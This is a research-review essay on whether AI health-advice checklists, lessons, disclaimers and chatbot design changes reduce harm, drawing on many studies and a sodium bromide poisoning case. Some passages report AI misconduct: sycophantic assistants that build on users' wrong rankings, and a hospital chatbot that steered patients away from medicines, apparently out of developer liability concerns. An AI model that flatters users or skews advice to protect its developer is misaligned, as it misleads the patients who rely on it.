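The best-documented case on which to test a whole checklist is that of a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide. His doctors' report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the case more cautiously than many retellings do. The man was surprised to find advice on cutting down sodium but not chloride. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself. He read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months. His blood bromide level reached 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

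The man's doctors didn't have the original chat, so they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. If the man received a similar reply, a typical checklist would have worked roughly as follows.

| Checklist item | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Don't use AI for emergencies, diagnosis or treatment | No warning, because he felt well and was asking about an ingredient |
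| Be wary of a confident tone | Little help, because the reply was already hedged |
| Look for made-up information | Nothing to find, because bromide does replace chloride in some products |
| Ask for sources and open them | Helpful only if he noticed that they weren't about food |
| Check that the information is up to date | Useful if he found old medical sources, since many medicines once contained bromide |
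| Ask again, or ask another chatbot | Probably bromide again, if he worded the question the same way |
| Give the chatbot the full context | Probably a different answer, if he wrote that he planned to eat it |
| Compare with a trusted medical source | A clear warning, if he searched for the effects of swallowing sodium bromide |
| Talk to a clinician before acting | Very probably a warning |

The checklist items for judging the answer do worst because the answer may not have contained a false statement. His question left out that he meant to eat the substance. Three items would have had a good chance of preventing the poisoning, and all three require him to mention that he meant to eat it or look up whether that was safe.

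He had also already compared sources, in a way. He found advice in the nutrition literature to cut sodium but not chloride, and could have inferred that chloride wasn't the problem. Instead, he took this as a gap in the research and set out to fill it. A checklist with a step for consulting reliable sources would have sent him back to the literature he had just misread, unless it also included a search for the dangers of the new substance.

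Talking to a clinician looks like the safest checklist item, but the man would have had to mention his experiment with sodium bromide. His doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested the compound. When he arrived at the emergency department, however, he told staff that he thought his neighbour was poisoning him, and at first he didn't report taking any medicines or supplements.

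## Whether lessons and warnings about AI change what users do

People can avoid hard-to-spot errors by not asking the questions that produce them. The Sydney Health Literacy Lab built a lesson on this idea and ran the most direct trial so far of teaching the public about AI health advice. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (2025), Ayre, Taba and colleagues report that the lesson made people less willing to ask ChatGPT risky questions. They didn't test whether it helped people recognise wrong answers. The few experiments that have tested this for any lesson about AI had mixed results, and in one of them the lesson mainly led people to reject good advice.

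### A lesson on what to ask ChatGPT

A member of the public proposed the research question, and six community members helped design the lesson and the trial. In late 2024, the researchers recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education. They randomly assigned participants to watch an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds, to look through seven images with the same content, or to read a government infographic on healthy eating. The analysis covered 592 people.

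All participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT each of seven questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Four were lower-risk questions, such as "What is gout?" The other three were requests for personal advice that normally requires a clinician, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

| Average score | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
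| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The animation lowered the average intention to ask higher-risk questions by 0.7 points, a fairly large effect given that scores had a standard deviation of about one point. Even so, the average after the animation was closer to the middle of the scale than to "definitely avoid".

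Trust in ChatGPT also fell, but people were just as willing as before to ask it what gout is. They had learned to tell lower-risk questions from higher-risk ones, even in new examples, rather than simply turning against ChatGPT. The animation may also have influenced the people who most needed it. In the other two groups, people who had trusted ChatGPT more at the start were more willing to ask higher-risk questions, but Ayre and colleagues did not report this difference in the animation group.

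The published group sizes are inconsistent. The abstract gives 191, 203 and 205, which add up to 599. In the table of participants, the column headings give 191, 211 and 205, but the totals at the bottom are 191, 203 and 198, which do add up to 592. The discrepancies are too small to explain the results.

A bigger limitation is that participants never saw an answer from ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the lesson helped them tell good advice from bad. The researchers measured intentions right after the lesson and didn't contact people again or observe what they later typed. About 41% of participants hadn't asked ChatGPT a health question in the previous six months, so many were describing plans for something they rarely did. Participants had to stay on the lesson's page for a set time, whereas someone who came across the animation on social media could scroll past it. The knowledge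 questions repeated the lesson's main messages, so a higher score mostly shows that people had paid attention.

Avoiding all three higher-risk questions may not be good for people. One was asking ChatGPT to interpret a blood test, where the average fell from 3.26 to 2.62. Rodman, who approves of using AI for lab reports, might count that drop as a loss. Another was asking whether to see a doctor about symptoms, where the average fell from 3.13 to 2.39. Based on the Oxford experiment, someone who switches from ChatGPT to a search engine may do no better, but someone who calls a nurse line can ask a trained person about the symptoms.

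### Warning cards and a rule for asking

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested much more detailed warnings than chatbots normally carry. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The other four each went through a set of cards. Each card described a risk, showed an example conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some sets covered the general risks of language models and others covered the risks for health. Half of the sets also explained how the models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

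The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and the health cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. The researchers had hoped the cards would also make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

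Confidence is hard to interpret here, because a good warning might rightly make people less sure of themselves. Accuracy would be a better measure, but no professional had validated the five ChatGPT answers, so we can't tell whether a trust score of 2.73 was more appropriate than 3.13. Two results suggest that the cards did more than make people wary of AI in general. They reduced people's preference for chatbots over web searches for medical questions and for help in living with a condition, but not for companionship. Also, the people who knew least about AI had trusted it most, and the cards narrowed that gap.

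Another approach is to teach people to ask better questions. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, had 300 people use a chatbot to find out about screening for breast or prostate cancer. Half of them first read the one-sentence "OARS rule", an instruction to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. Raters who didn't know who had read the rule scored the chatbots' answers on criteria such as the numbers on benefits and harms and the quality of the evidence.

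Without the rule, the answers earned only 17% of the possible points on one scoring scheme and 13% on the other. The rule raised the scores moderately, but they stayed well below the standard. This is a good result for a one-sentence rule, especially since the average question grew by less than a word, from 7.3 words to 8.2. The scoring was strict, however, because participants asked about screening in general and one scheme gave most of its points for details of a particular test. The chatbots, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, are also old now.

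Unlike a warning, the rule improves the advice before anyone has to judge it. Rebitschek and colleagues didn't test whether participants understood the better answers or would have made better decisions about screening. Practice didn't seem to teach the same skill. Among people without the rule, those who more often used chatbots for health got worse answers, after allowing for their general experience with the technology.

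### Lessons tested on right and wrong answers

To measure discernment, researchers have to show people both right and wrong answers. Puppart and Aru (2025) did this with maths puzzles in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a short general description of ChatGPT or a longer text, which took about four minutes to read and also covered how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then saw eight puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

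Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. On average, they made about 3.4 mistakes in eight decisions, compared with 3.0 in the other group. They nevertheless felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely.

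Taking longer to decide didn't help students tell right suggestions from wrong ones either. Students who spent more time on suggestions rejected more of them, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Rejecting a wrong suggestion often didn't help, because the student then had to solve the puzzle alone. Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong suggestions and found the right answer in only 22 of those cases.

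The experiment had 36 students, far too few to show that such lessons do harm. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text about an AI's weakness on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. The texts, tasks and AI systems all differed, so it's hard to say why the Estonian text did worse.

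Many checklists simply tell people to be sceptical, and there is some evidence against this advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four experiments in which 131 people sorted images with help from what they believed was an AI. Some told real photographs from AI-generated ones, and others classified geometric shapes. The researchers told half the participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice critically, and gave the rest neutral instructions. They then made the advice worse for part of the experiment, when scepticism should have been most useful. The sceptical instruction didn't improve performance, and if anything made it worse. It also didn't change how much trust or distrust people reported.

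One reason may be that the instruction didn't give people any new way to tell good advice from bad. A user who is told to "be critical" of an answer about a rash still needs something to compare it with.

As in the studies of health websites, hours of teaching had more encouraging results than a few minutes of reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop with practice for school pupils, who then used a chatbot for a science task. It reports that pupils who had attended were less likely to accept vague ready-made questions and more likely to ask follow-up questions when they did accept them. Well-specified questions made it easier for all pupils to judge whether the answers were correct, but helped the workshop group more, which the researchers took as evidence of better judgement. Pupils weren't assigned at random, so other differences between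 the groups may have contributed.

Lessons about AI can raise people's literacy scores without any sign that their judgement has improved. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned how language models work by playing the part of one during its training. They scored 55.2 on a questionnaire about their AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for a control group. Trust fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because the control group's material also covered AI's limitations. Neither measure shows whether people became better at spotting errors.

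Training can also address chatbots' tendency to agree with users. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to build on their mistakes. Lessons on writing prompts to avoid this made the assistant less likely to copy wrong rankings, but didn't stop errors from carrying over. Patients who had learned to leave their own theory of what's wrong out of the chat would also have to remember to do so while in pain.

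### A disclaimer, highlighting and a missing answer

A reminder built into the chatbot reaches people when they need it, so they don't have to remember a lesson. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three kinds of reminder in an online experiment with 400 Americans. Part of the experiment used two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants answered each question alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had arranged for this advice to be wrong half the time.

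One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw the advice with the words the model had been less certain about highlighted in red or pink. The fourth got an argument that supported one of the options without naming it, so they had to work out which one it was. The results below are for cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

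| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Option not named | 58% | 37% |

All three changes led people to follow bad advice less often, but only the disclaimer significantly improved discernment. With plain advice, people followed right answers 1.17 times as often as wrong ones. The disclaimer raised this ratio to 1.62 (p = 0.04). It was also the simplest of the three and added little reading time.

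Participants weren't supposed to consult anything outside the experiment, so they couldn't act on the reminder to verify. If the disclaimer worked, it must have made them think harder about the argument in front of them. Thinking harder can help with a logic puzzle, which contains everything needed to solve it, but it would help much less with a question about a drug interaction, where a reader who doesn't know the answer can't find it by thinking.

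There are other reasons to expect less from disclaimers in daily life. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve discernment in the other half of the experiment, where participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. None of the three changes significantly increased the number of correct answers to the logic questions. Across all groups, participants got 36% right alone and 46% with advice, but could have got 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the advice. The experiment took about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same message every day may learn to ignore it.

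Participants were poor at recognizing their mistakes. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

### What extra caution costs

Highlighting shows the trade-off most clearly. It cut the share of wrong advice that people followed by 18 percentage points, from 56% to 38%, but it also cut the share of right advice they followed by 14 points, from 66% to 52%. (The second drop could be due to chance, with p = 0.1, so the calculation below is an illustration.)

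In the experiment, half the advice was wrong. For every 100 pieces of advice, highlighting would have stopped people from following nine wrong answers and led them to reject seven right ones. If only 10 answers in 100 were wrong and people reacted to the highlighting in the same way, it would prevent fewer than two mistakes and lead people to reject almost 13 right answers. Highlighting would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer were at least about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

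A warning that makes people equally doubtful of good and bad AI advice could reduce harm for some health questions and increase it for others. It could protect a patient who asks how to stop an epilepsy drug, because following a bad plan can be fatal, while a patient who rejects a sound one can still ask the prescriber. The same warning could endanger someone with chest pain, who could die if they ignore correct advice to call an ambulance.

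So a fall in trust doesn't by itself show that a lesson or warning works. Ayre et al. and Zhou et al. both found lower trust, but neither measured how many good answers people would have rejected as a result.

### Source links, counterarguments and answering first

Some changes to a chatbot may reduce both kinds of mistake. Source links are the most promising for health because users can check answers against the sources. In experiments reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), these links made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. The chatbot's own explanations were less helpful because they increased trust in both right and wrong answers, according to a summary of the experiments in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026).

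It's unclear how far this applies to everyday use, where people click very few of the links they are shown. A link that nobody opens could make a wrong answer more convincing. Many of the links that GPT-5.2 gave for questions about lymphoma also didn't work.

Chatbots can also express uncertainty in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites an experiment in which people were less likely to follow wrong answers that included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. Such a phrase is useful only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide did so after reading a hedged answer.

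The AI assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave users supporting arguments when their trust in it was low and counterarguments when their trust was high, rather than pushing everyone towards the same level of caution. The share of right advice that low-trust users rejected fell from 65% to 44%, and the share of wrong advice that high-trust users followed fell from 56% to 42%. But this design requires measuring each user's trust, and a company might not want its chatbot to argue against its own answers when talking to its most loyal customers.

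People can also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this, along with delaying the AI's recommendation, among the methods researchers have tried for reducing over-reliance. In the law-school experiment every group answered first, so even the group with plain advice already had some of this benefit, which makes the remaining 56% rate of following wrong advice look worse.

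For health questions, deciding on an answer before asking a chatbot could backfire. If a man decides that his headache is a migraine and then asks ChatGPT whether it could be one, ChatGPT may agree because he suggested it. Its agreement could make him more confident without being evidence that he is right, as in the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues. He would probably do better to write down his guess and keep it out of the chat.

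### How often chatbots still show a medical disclaimer

Chatbots have largely stopped telling people that they aren't doctors, at least in the answers themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 questions based on common patient searches to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement was:

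- 26.3% for 2022
- 12.4% for 2023
- 7.5% for 2024
- 0.97% for 2025

The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the exact rate of decline doesn't mean much. The low figure for 2025 is more reliable because it covers four models from different companies, two of which gave no disclaimers. Disclaimers were also rare where a mistake could be most dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 2.5% of answers about medication safety and 4.8% of answers about emergencies, compared with 14.1% of answers about treating symptoms.

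Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer with 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. The decline for OpenAI's models is clearer. On images, the models that made more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers. The researchers see this as a safety concern because even an accurate model is no substitute for professional care, but it also means some of the missing disclaimers would have accompanied better answers.

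Newer models vary widely in how often they tell users that they aren't doctors. In *Curbside Chatbots*, which covers mental health, 14% of replies to patients and caregivers included a statement that the model wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified. Twenty-one of the 41 models included one in fewer than 2% of their replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Sharma and colleagues deliberately didn't count advice to see a professional, which is still very common, so their results don't mean that chatbots had stopped sending people to doctors.

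Other researchers have found far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports a disclaimer rate of 82.8% for written questions about back pain, but only 28% when the questions included images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, although Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in the late-2024 versions of the same model. The studies differ in their questions, model versions and definitions of a disclaimer, so no single percentage describes how often chatbots warn people.

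These percentages also leave out the line at the bottom of the ChatGPT and Gemini screens saying that AI can make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues used the models through programming interfaces, where that line doesn't appear. A typical user therefore still sees a warning, but it's the same for medical questions as for any others.

There is little good evidence on how medical disclaimers affect health decisions. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. On average, about 75% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and about 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. Participants therefore told them apart reasonably well, although the inaccurate answers may have been easier to spot than real errors. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people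 wanted a second opinion. The researchers didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and they classified the answers themselves without a clinician, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* calls the wider evidence inconclusive. It cites one study in which disclaimers had little effect and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Wording may explain some of the difference, because "AI can make mistakes", unlike "ring your doctor today", doesn't tell people what to do.

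A disclaimer would be most useful if it appeared mainly on dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked for this in ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case included a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often they were potentially harmful, so patients could not have relied on a missing disclaimer as a sign of a safer answer.

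Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. The model would have to detect that a question was serious to adapt the disclaimer, and a model that detects an emergency can give advice to call an ambulance.

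## Whether better checking would mean less harm, and for whom

Even if a checklist makes people better at telling right advice from wrong, they are safer only if it also changes what they do about their health. Few researchers have studied whether it does.

### What happened to people's health

Mohamed and colleagues reviewed twelve studies of training, four of which measured an outcome related to health. In those four, only the course for people with HIV in Atlanta produced a significant gain. People who took the course had more social support than the control group three, six and nine months later, and less depression at six months.

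Both results matter to people with HIV, but neither shows that anyone avoided an error. The course also taught basic internet skills, so people may have just found more company online, and depression improved at only one of the three follow-ups. To show that the course prevented harm, the researchers would have needed to record outcomes such as how many people stopped a treatment because of a bad website. *Interventions for enhancing consumers' online health literacy* reports another result that is more relevant to safety. People who took the course talked to a health provider about online information more often, which gives the provider a chance to correct mistakes.

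The other three studies add little evidence. After a pharmacy outreach programme for older people, participants took their medicines more reliably and had lower blood sugar and blood pressure, but Mohamed and colleagues had no statistical results to report. Talking to pharmacists about their medicines could also have helped participants in these ways without improving their judgement of websites. An educational video made no significant difference to self-care. In a study on COVID-19, people with more accurate beliefs reported taking more precautions, but the lesson hadn't made beliefs significantly more accurate, so the precautions can't be attributed to it.

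There is even less evidence for chatbots. In their review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) report a lack of direct evidence on whether wrong AI advice leads to delayed treatment, complications, hospital stays or deaths. No study seems to have linked checking a chatbot's advice to less harm, which is unsurprising when the harm itself is so poorly measured. *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models in the care of older people* covers nine studies, none of which tested whether the chatbot improved anyone's health.

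Surveys suggest that AI advice changes whether people seek care. In a Polish survey reported in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, 144 of the 519 people (27.7%) who had used AI before seeing a doctor said they had also skipped a visit because AI suggested they didn't need one. Of the 880 people who used AI for health at all, 377 had changed something about their health without asking a doctor first, and 56 of those had stopped taking a medication. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Health Consumers* reports that 22.3% of participants in Saudi Arabia had postponed a visit because AI reassured them, while 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it.

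Postponing a visit may be a good decision if the problem is a cold. To find out whether checking helps, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they had checked, and have a clinician judge whether they needed the visit.

The Canadian survey that Flashman cites also can't show whether checking protected anyone, because it compared people who followed AI's health advice with people who didn't. It covered 5,000 people in November 2025, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026), and linked following the advice with harm. CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026) explains that harm meant people said they had had an adverse reaction or a negative effect on their health.

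Doctors see the harm more clearly. In another Canadian survey, 97% said they had stepped in to prevent or deal with harm after a patient followed false health information from the internet, including AI advice, according to McGill University's *Expert* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often this happens, because a doctor who has stepped in once counts the same as one who does it every week. Doctors also rarely hear about patients whose own checks worked.

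### One thousand answers

A checklist prevents harm only when users apply it, it catches the error, and they act on the warning, so its benefit can shrink at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots give 100 dangerously wrong answers. Users check 30% of them, the checklist catches 40% of the errors in the answers they check, and 70% of the people it warns avoid the harmful action. Users would then check 30 answers, catch 12 errors and avoid about eight harmful actions (100 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 8.4). The other 92 or so people would follow the bad advice.

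Users would also check 270 of the 900 sound answers. If the check made them doubt 15% of these, they would reject about 40 sound answers, or almost five for every harmful action prevented.

The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time and, for comparison, of halving the errors at the source. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Harmful actions prevented | Good answers rejected |
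|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 40.5 |
| Users check 60% of answers, not 30% | 16.8 | 81 |
| The check catches 80% of errors, not 40% | 16.8 | 40.5 |
| Everyone who gets a warning acts better, not 70% | 12 | 40.5 |
| The check casts doubt on 5% of sound answers, not 15% | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| 10 answers are dangerously wrong, not 100 | 0.8 | 44.6 |
| The developer halves the errors, and nobody checks | 50 | 0 |
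| The developer halves the errors, and users check as before | 54.2 | 42.8 |

Doubling how often people check AI health advice prevents as much harm as doubling the share of errors that each check catches. But checking twice as often also doubles the number of good answers people reject, which a better check wouldn't necessarily do. A campaign that only reminds people to check more often would therefore be a poor substitute for an effective check.

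Choosing what to check could help more than either. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers are about medicines or urgent symptoms, and these contain 80 of the 100 dangerous errors. If people checked only those 200, they would do a third less checking than before, but would still prevent about 22 harmful actions and reject only 18 good answers. This is another reason to prefer rules about high-risk questions to "cross-check everything", as long as people can recognise a high-risk question when they ask one.

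Checking alone would prevent as much harm as halving the errors only if all three percentages (the answers checked, the errors caught and the people who act better) reached about 80%. No study of checking comes close to suggesting that this is realistic. But the 50% cut in errors is also an assumption, and the table's figure of zero people losing good advice depends on how the developer achieves that cut. If a safeguard also withheld one in ten sound answers, 90 people would lose good advice, more than twice as many as under the original checklist.

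The example also treats the steps as independent, but people who check may be better at spotting errors, which would raise the benefit, or they may be people who would have seen a doctor anyway, which would lower it. It counts every dangerous error equally, although the errors people catch may be the less serious ones.

Even so, the example helps to explain why nobody has measured the effect on health directly. Suppose one user in 100 comes to serious harm from AI advice each year, and a checklist prevents 8.4% of those harms. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 210,000 people in each group to detect the difference. If the harm affected one user in 1,000, it would need more than two million in each. A trial of whether people seek the right level of care would be much easier to run, because wrong decisions are far more common than serious harm.

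### A cautious chatbot in a Chinese hospital

The example assumes that caution affects only whether people follow the AI's answer. It may also change the care they get from their doctor. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot at a large public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, the researchers randomly gave half of them access to the chatbot, usually about a day before the visit. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits.

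The chatbot's advice was more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually brought up these subjects itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, for example, while the chatbot mentioned them in 59% of its replies.

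Patients' care then shifted in the same directions. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from around 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from around 23%. Total spending didn't change significantly. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so the effect on those who did was probably much larger. Chen and colleagues estimate that using it reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 27 points and raised the share with a test by 16 points.

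The researchers randomised access to the chatbot but not how cautious it was, so other parts of the conversation may have contributed. For example, patients may get different treatment just because they have practised describing a symptom. But the researchers' explanation fits the details well. Prescriptions fell and tests rose, as the chatbot's advice would suggest, and both changes were larger among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere.

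Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer could face a lawsuit over a harmful drug recommendation, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. When they put the same patients' questions to six other models, all six recommended tests far more freely than medicines.

Access also seemed to make patients less willing to follow their doctor's advice, even though the screen displayed a prominent reminder that clinical decisions should follow the doctor's recommendations. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access intended to comply fully, compared with about 90% of the others, but only 13% of patients answered the survey. The hospital's records showed no clear difference in how many people bought their medicines or completed their tests, so the change in intentions may not have affected what they did.

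It isn't clear whether any of this was good for patients overall, and Chen and colleagues don't try to say. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been needed. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks (by 1.2 points, a marginal result), which could mean they had recovered or just that they sought less care.

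A checklist could have similar side effects. "Be wary of what AI tells you about medicines" is meant to protect people from a chatbot's mistakes, but it might also make a patient wary enough to turn down a drug that a doctor prescribes. A trial of a checklist should therefore look at how patients respond to their doctors' advice as well as which chatbot answers they reject.

### Who would benefit

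A checklist may help most the people who need it least, because disadvantages at each step multiply. In another invented example, two groups each receive 100 dangerous answers. The first group are confident readers with a regular doctor. They check half of the answers, catch 60% of the errors in those they check, and act better on 90% of the errors they catch, so they avoid 27 harmful actions. The second group read with difficulty and have no doctor. Their figures are 20%, 30% and 40%, so they avoid about two. The second group does roughly half as well at each step but gets less than a tenth of the benefit. If the AI gave half as many dangerous answers, each group would avoid 50 harmful actions.

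Research on training gives some support for this. Mohamed and colleagues list poor health or reading literacy as an obstacle in two of their twelve studies, and a high level of education as a help in three. The Atlanta course, the only one with a significant effect on a health outcome, excluded people who read poorly, so its results can't show what training does for those most likely to struggle with a written checklist.

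In the Sydney Health Literacy Lab's trial, however, Ayre and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their lesson on higher-risk questions depended on people's health literacy, digital health literacy, age or gender. This is encouraging because they designed the lesson in plain language for people without a university education. Other teaching, such as the booklet on disease risk and the warning cards that Zhou and colleagues tested, has also reached people who started with less.

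But Ayre and colleagues couldn't have detected a modest difference. Only 103 of their 592 participants had limited or marginal health literacy, which is about 34 in each of the three groups. Nobody in the trial had a degree, so it couldn't compare graduates with everyone else. The trial also measured only intentions. Two people may be equally determined to avoid asking AI a risky question, but the one with a doctor will find it much easier to do so.

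Older people can benefit from training at least as much as younger people. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested short video lessons with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone used the same medical chatbot, but half first watched videos on topics such as how to start and end a conversation. The researchers used the conversations to score how aware people seemed of their own health needs. The lessons raised the score by 0.76 points among people aged 40 or over, twice the gain among younger people (0.38). Rural participants gained less (0.53) than urban ones (0.73).

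These lessons taught people to use a chatbot, not to catch its mistakes. Li and colleagues judged all of the chatbot's replies safe and free of invented information, so participants had no mistakes to catch. The trial still suggests that older people can benefit from teaching designed with their help. In the Sichuan hospital, where patients received only a link, those who used the chatbot were more often young, male and employed.

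Language may be a bigger obstacle. Five of the studies that Mohamed and colleagues reviewed were in English with English-speaking participants, and only 28 people in the Sydney trial spoke another language at home. Yet Ayre and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with limited health literacy, or who didn't speak their country's main language, were more likely to use AI tools for health. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question in Somali may be doing so because the health service's website is only in English. To check the answer against that website, she would have to read the English she was using ChatGPT to avoid. A translated checklist would help her only if the sources it recommends were also in Somali.

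Illness can make checking easier or harder. Someone who has had diabetes for ten years knows the vocabulary and probably has regular appointments where they can ask questions. Alzghaibi (2026), in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, surveyed 475 people with diabetes or high blood pressure, recruited through online groups. About 55% agreed that they used a chatbot to verify health information they had seen on social media or elsewhere online. A checklist that asks these people to check the chatbot itself would have to explain what to use instead. Alzghaibi analysed how such checking was related to trust in chatbots, not to people's health, and most of the participants were graduates.

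Someone who suddenly falls ill, with crushing chest pain for example, can't be expected to compare sources. An emergency number at the top of a guide is more useful to them than the rest of the guide.

Access to a clinician probably matters most, because it determines what people can do once they doubt an answer. In the example with 1,000 answers, the checklist would prevent about two harmful actions if only 20% of the people who got a warning could act better, down from eight at the original 70%. Margot Burnell, president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that poor access to care leaves people "little choice but to turn to dubious sources". A free nurse line would help them more than better instructions for judging an answer.

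### False confidence and blame

A check that misses an error can be worse than no check, because it gives people a reason to trust the answer. In the example, users check 30 dangerous answers and miss the error in 18. Suppose four of those 18 users had planned to call a doctor but decided not to because the answer passed the check. The checklist would then prevent about four harmful actions overall instead of eight.

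Training can leave people feeling better informed without improving their decisions, as it did with the Estonian students, though nobody knows how often this happens. Confidence can also be justified. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a Google study that offered 5,960 American adults chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and independent clinicians also rated their conversations as more thorough. But the survey came straight after the conversation, so it didn't measure whether the appointments went any better.

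Checklist writers can limit false confidence by stating what a check can and can't find. For example, they could warn readers that an answer may still be wrong for them even if its sources look good. This is less satisfying to read than a list of ticks, but it leaves people a reason to call the doctor.

When a health service publishes rules for using AI safely, it also makes it easy to blame injured people for breaking them. By that standard, Bowen Wan was at fault for using ChatGPT to change her epilepsy medication, even though a rule against doing so would have been harder for her to follow than for most people who write such guides.

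The public doesn't seem to hold users mainly responsible. In the Canadian Medical Association's survey, 90% said governments were responsible for curbing false health information and 87% said social media platforms were. But the question was about false information in general, and people may judge an individual user more harshly. Researchers could test this by describing the same injury to two groups, telling only one that the patient had been given a checklist, and asking both who was at fault.

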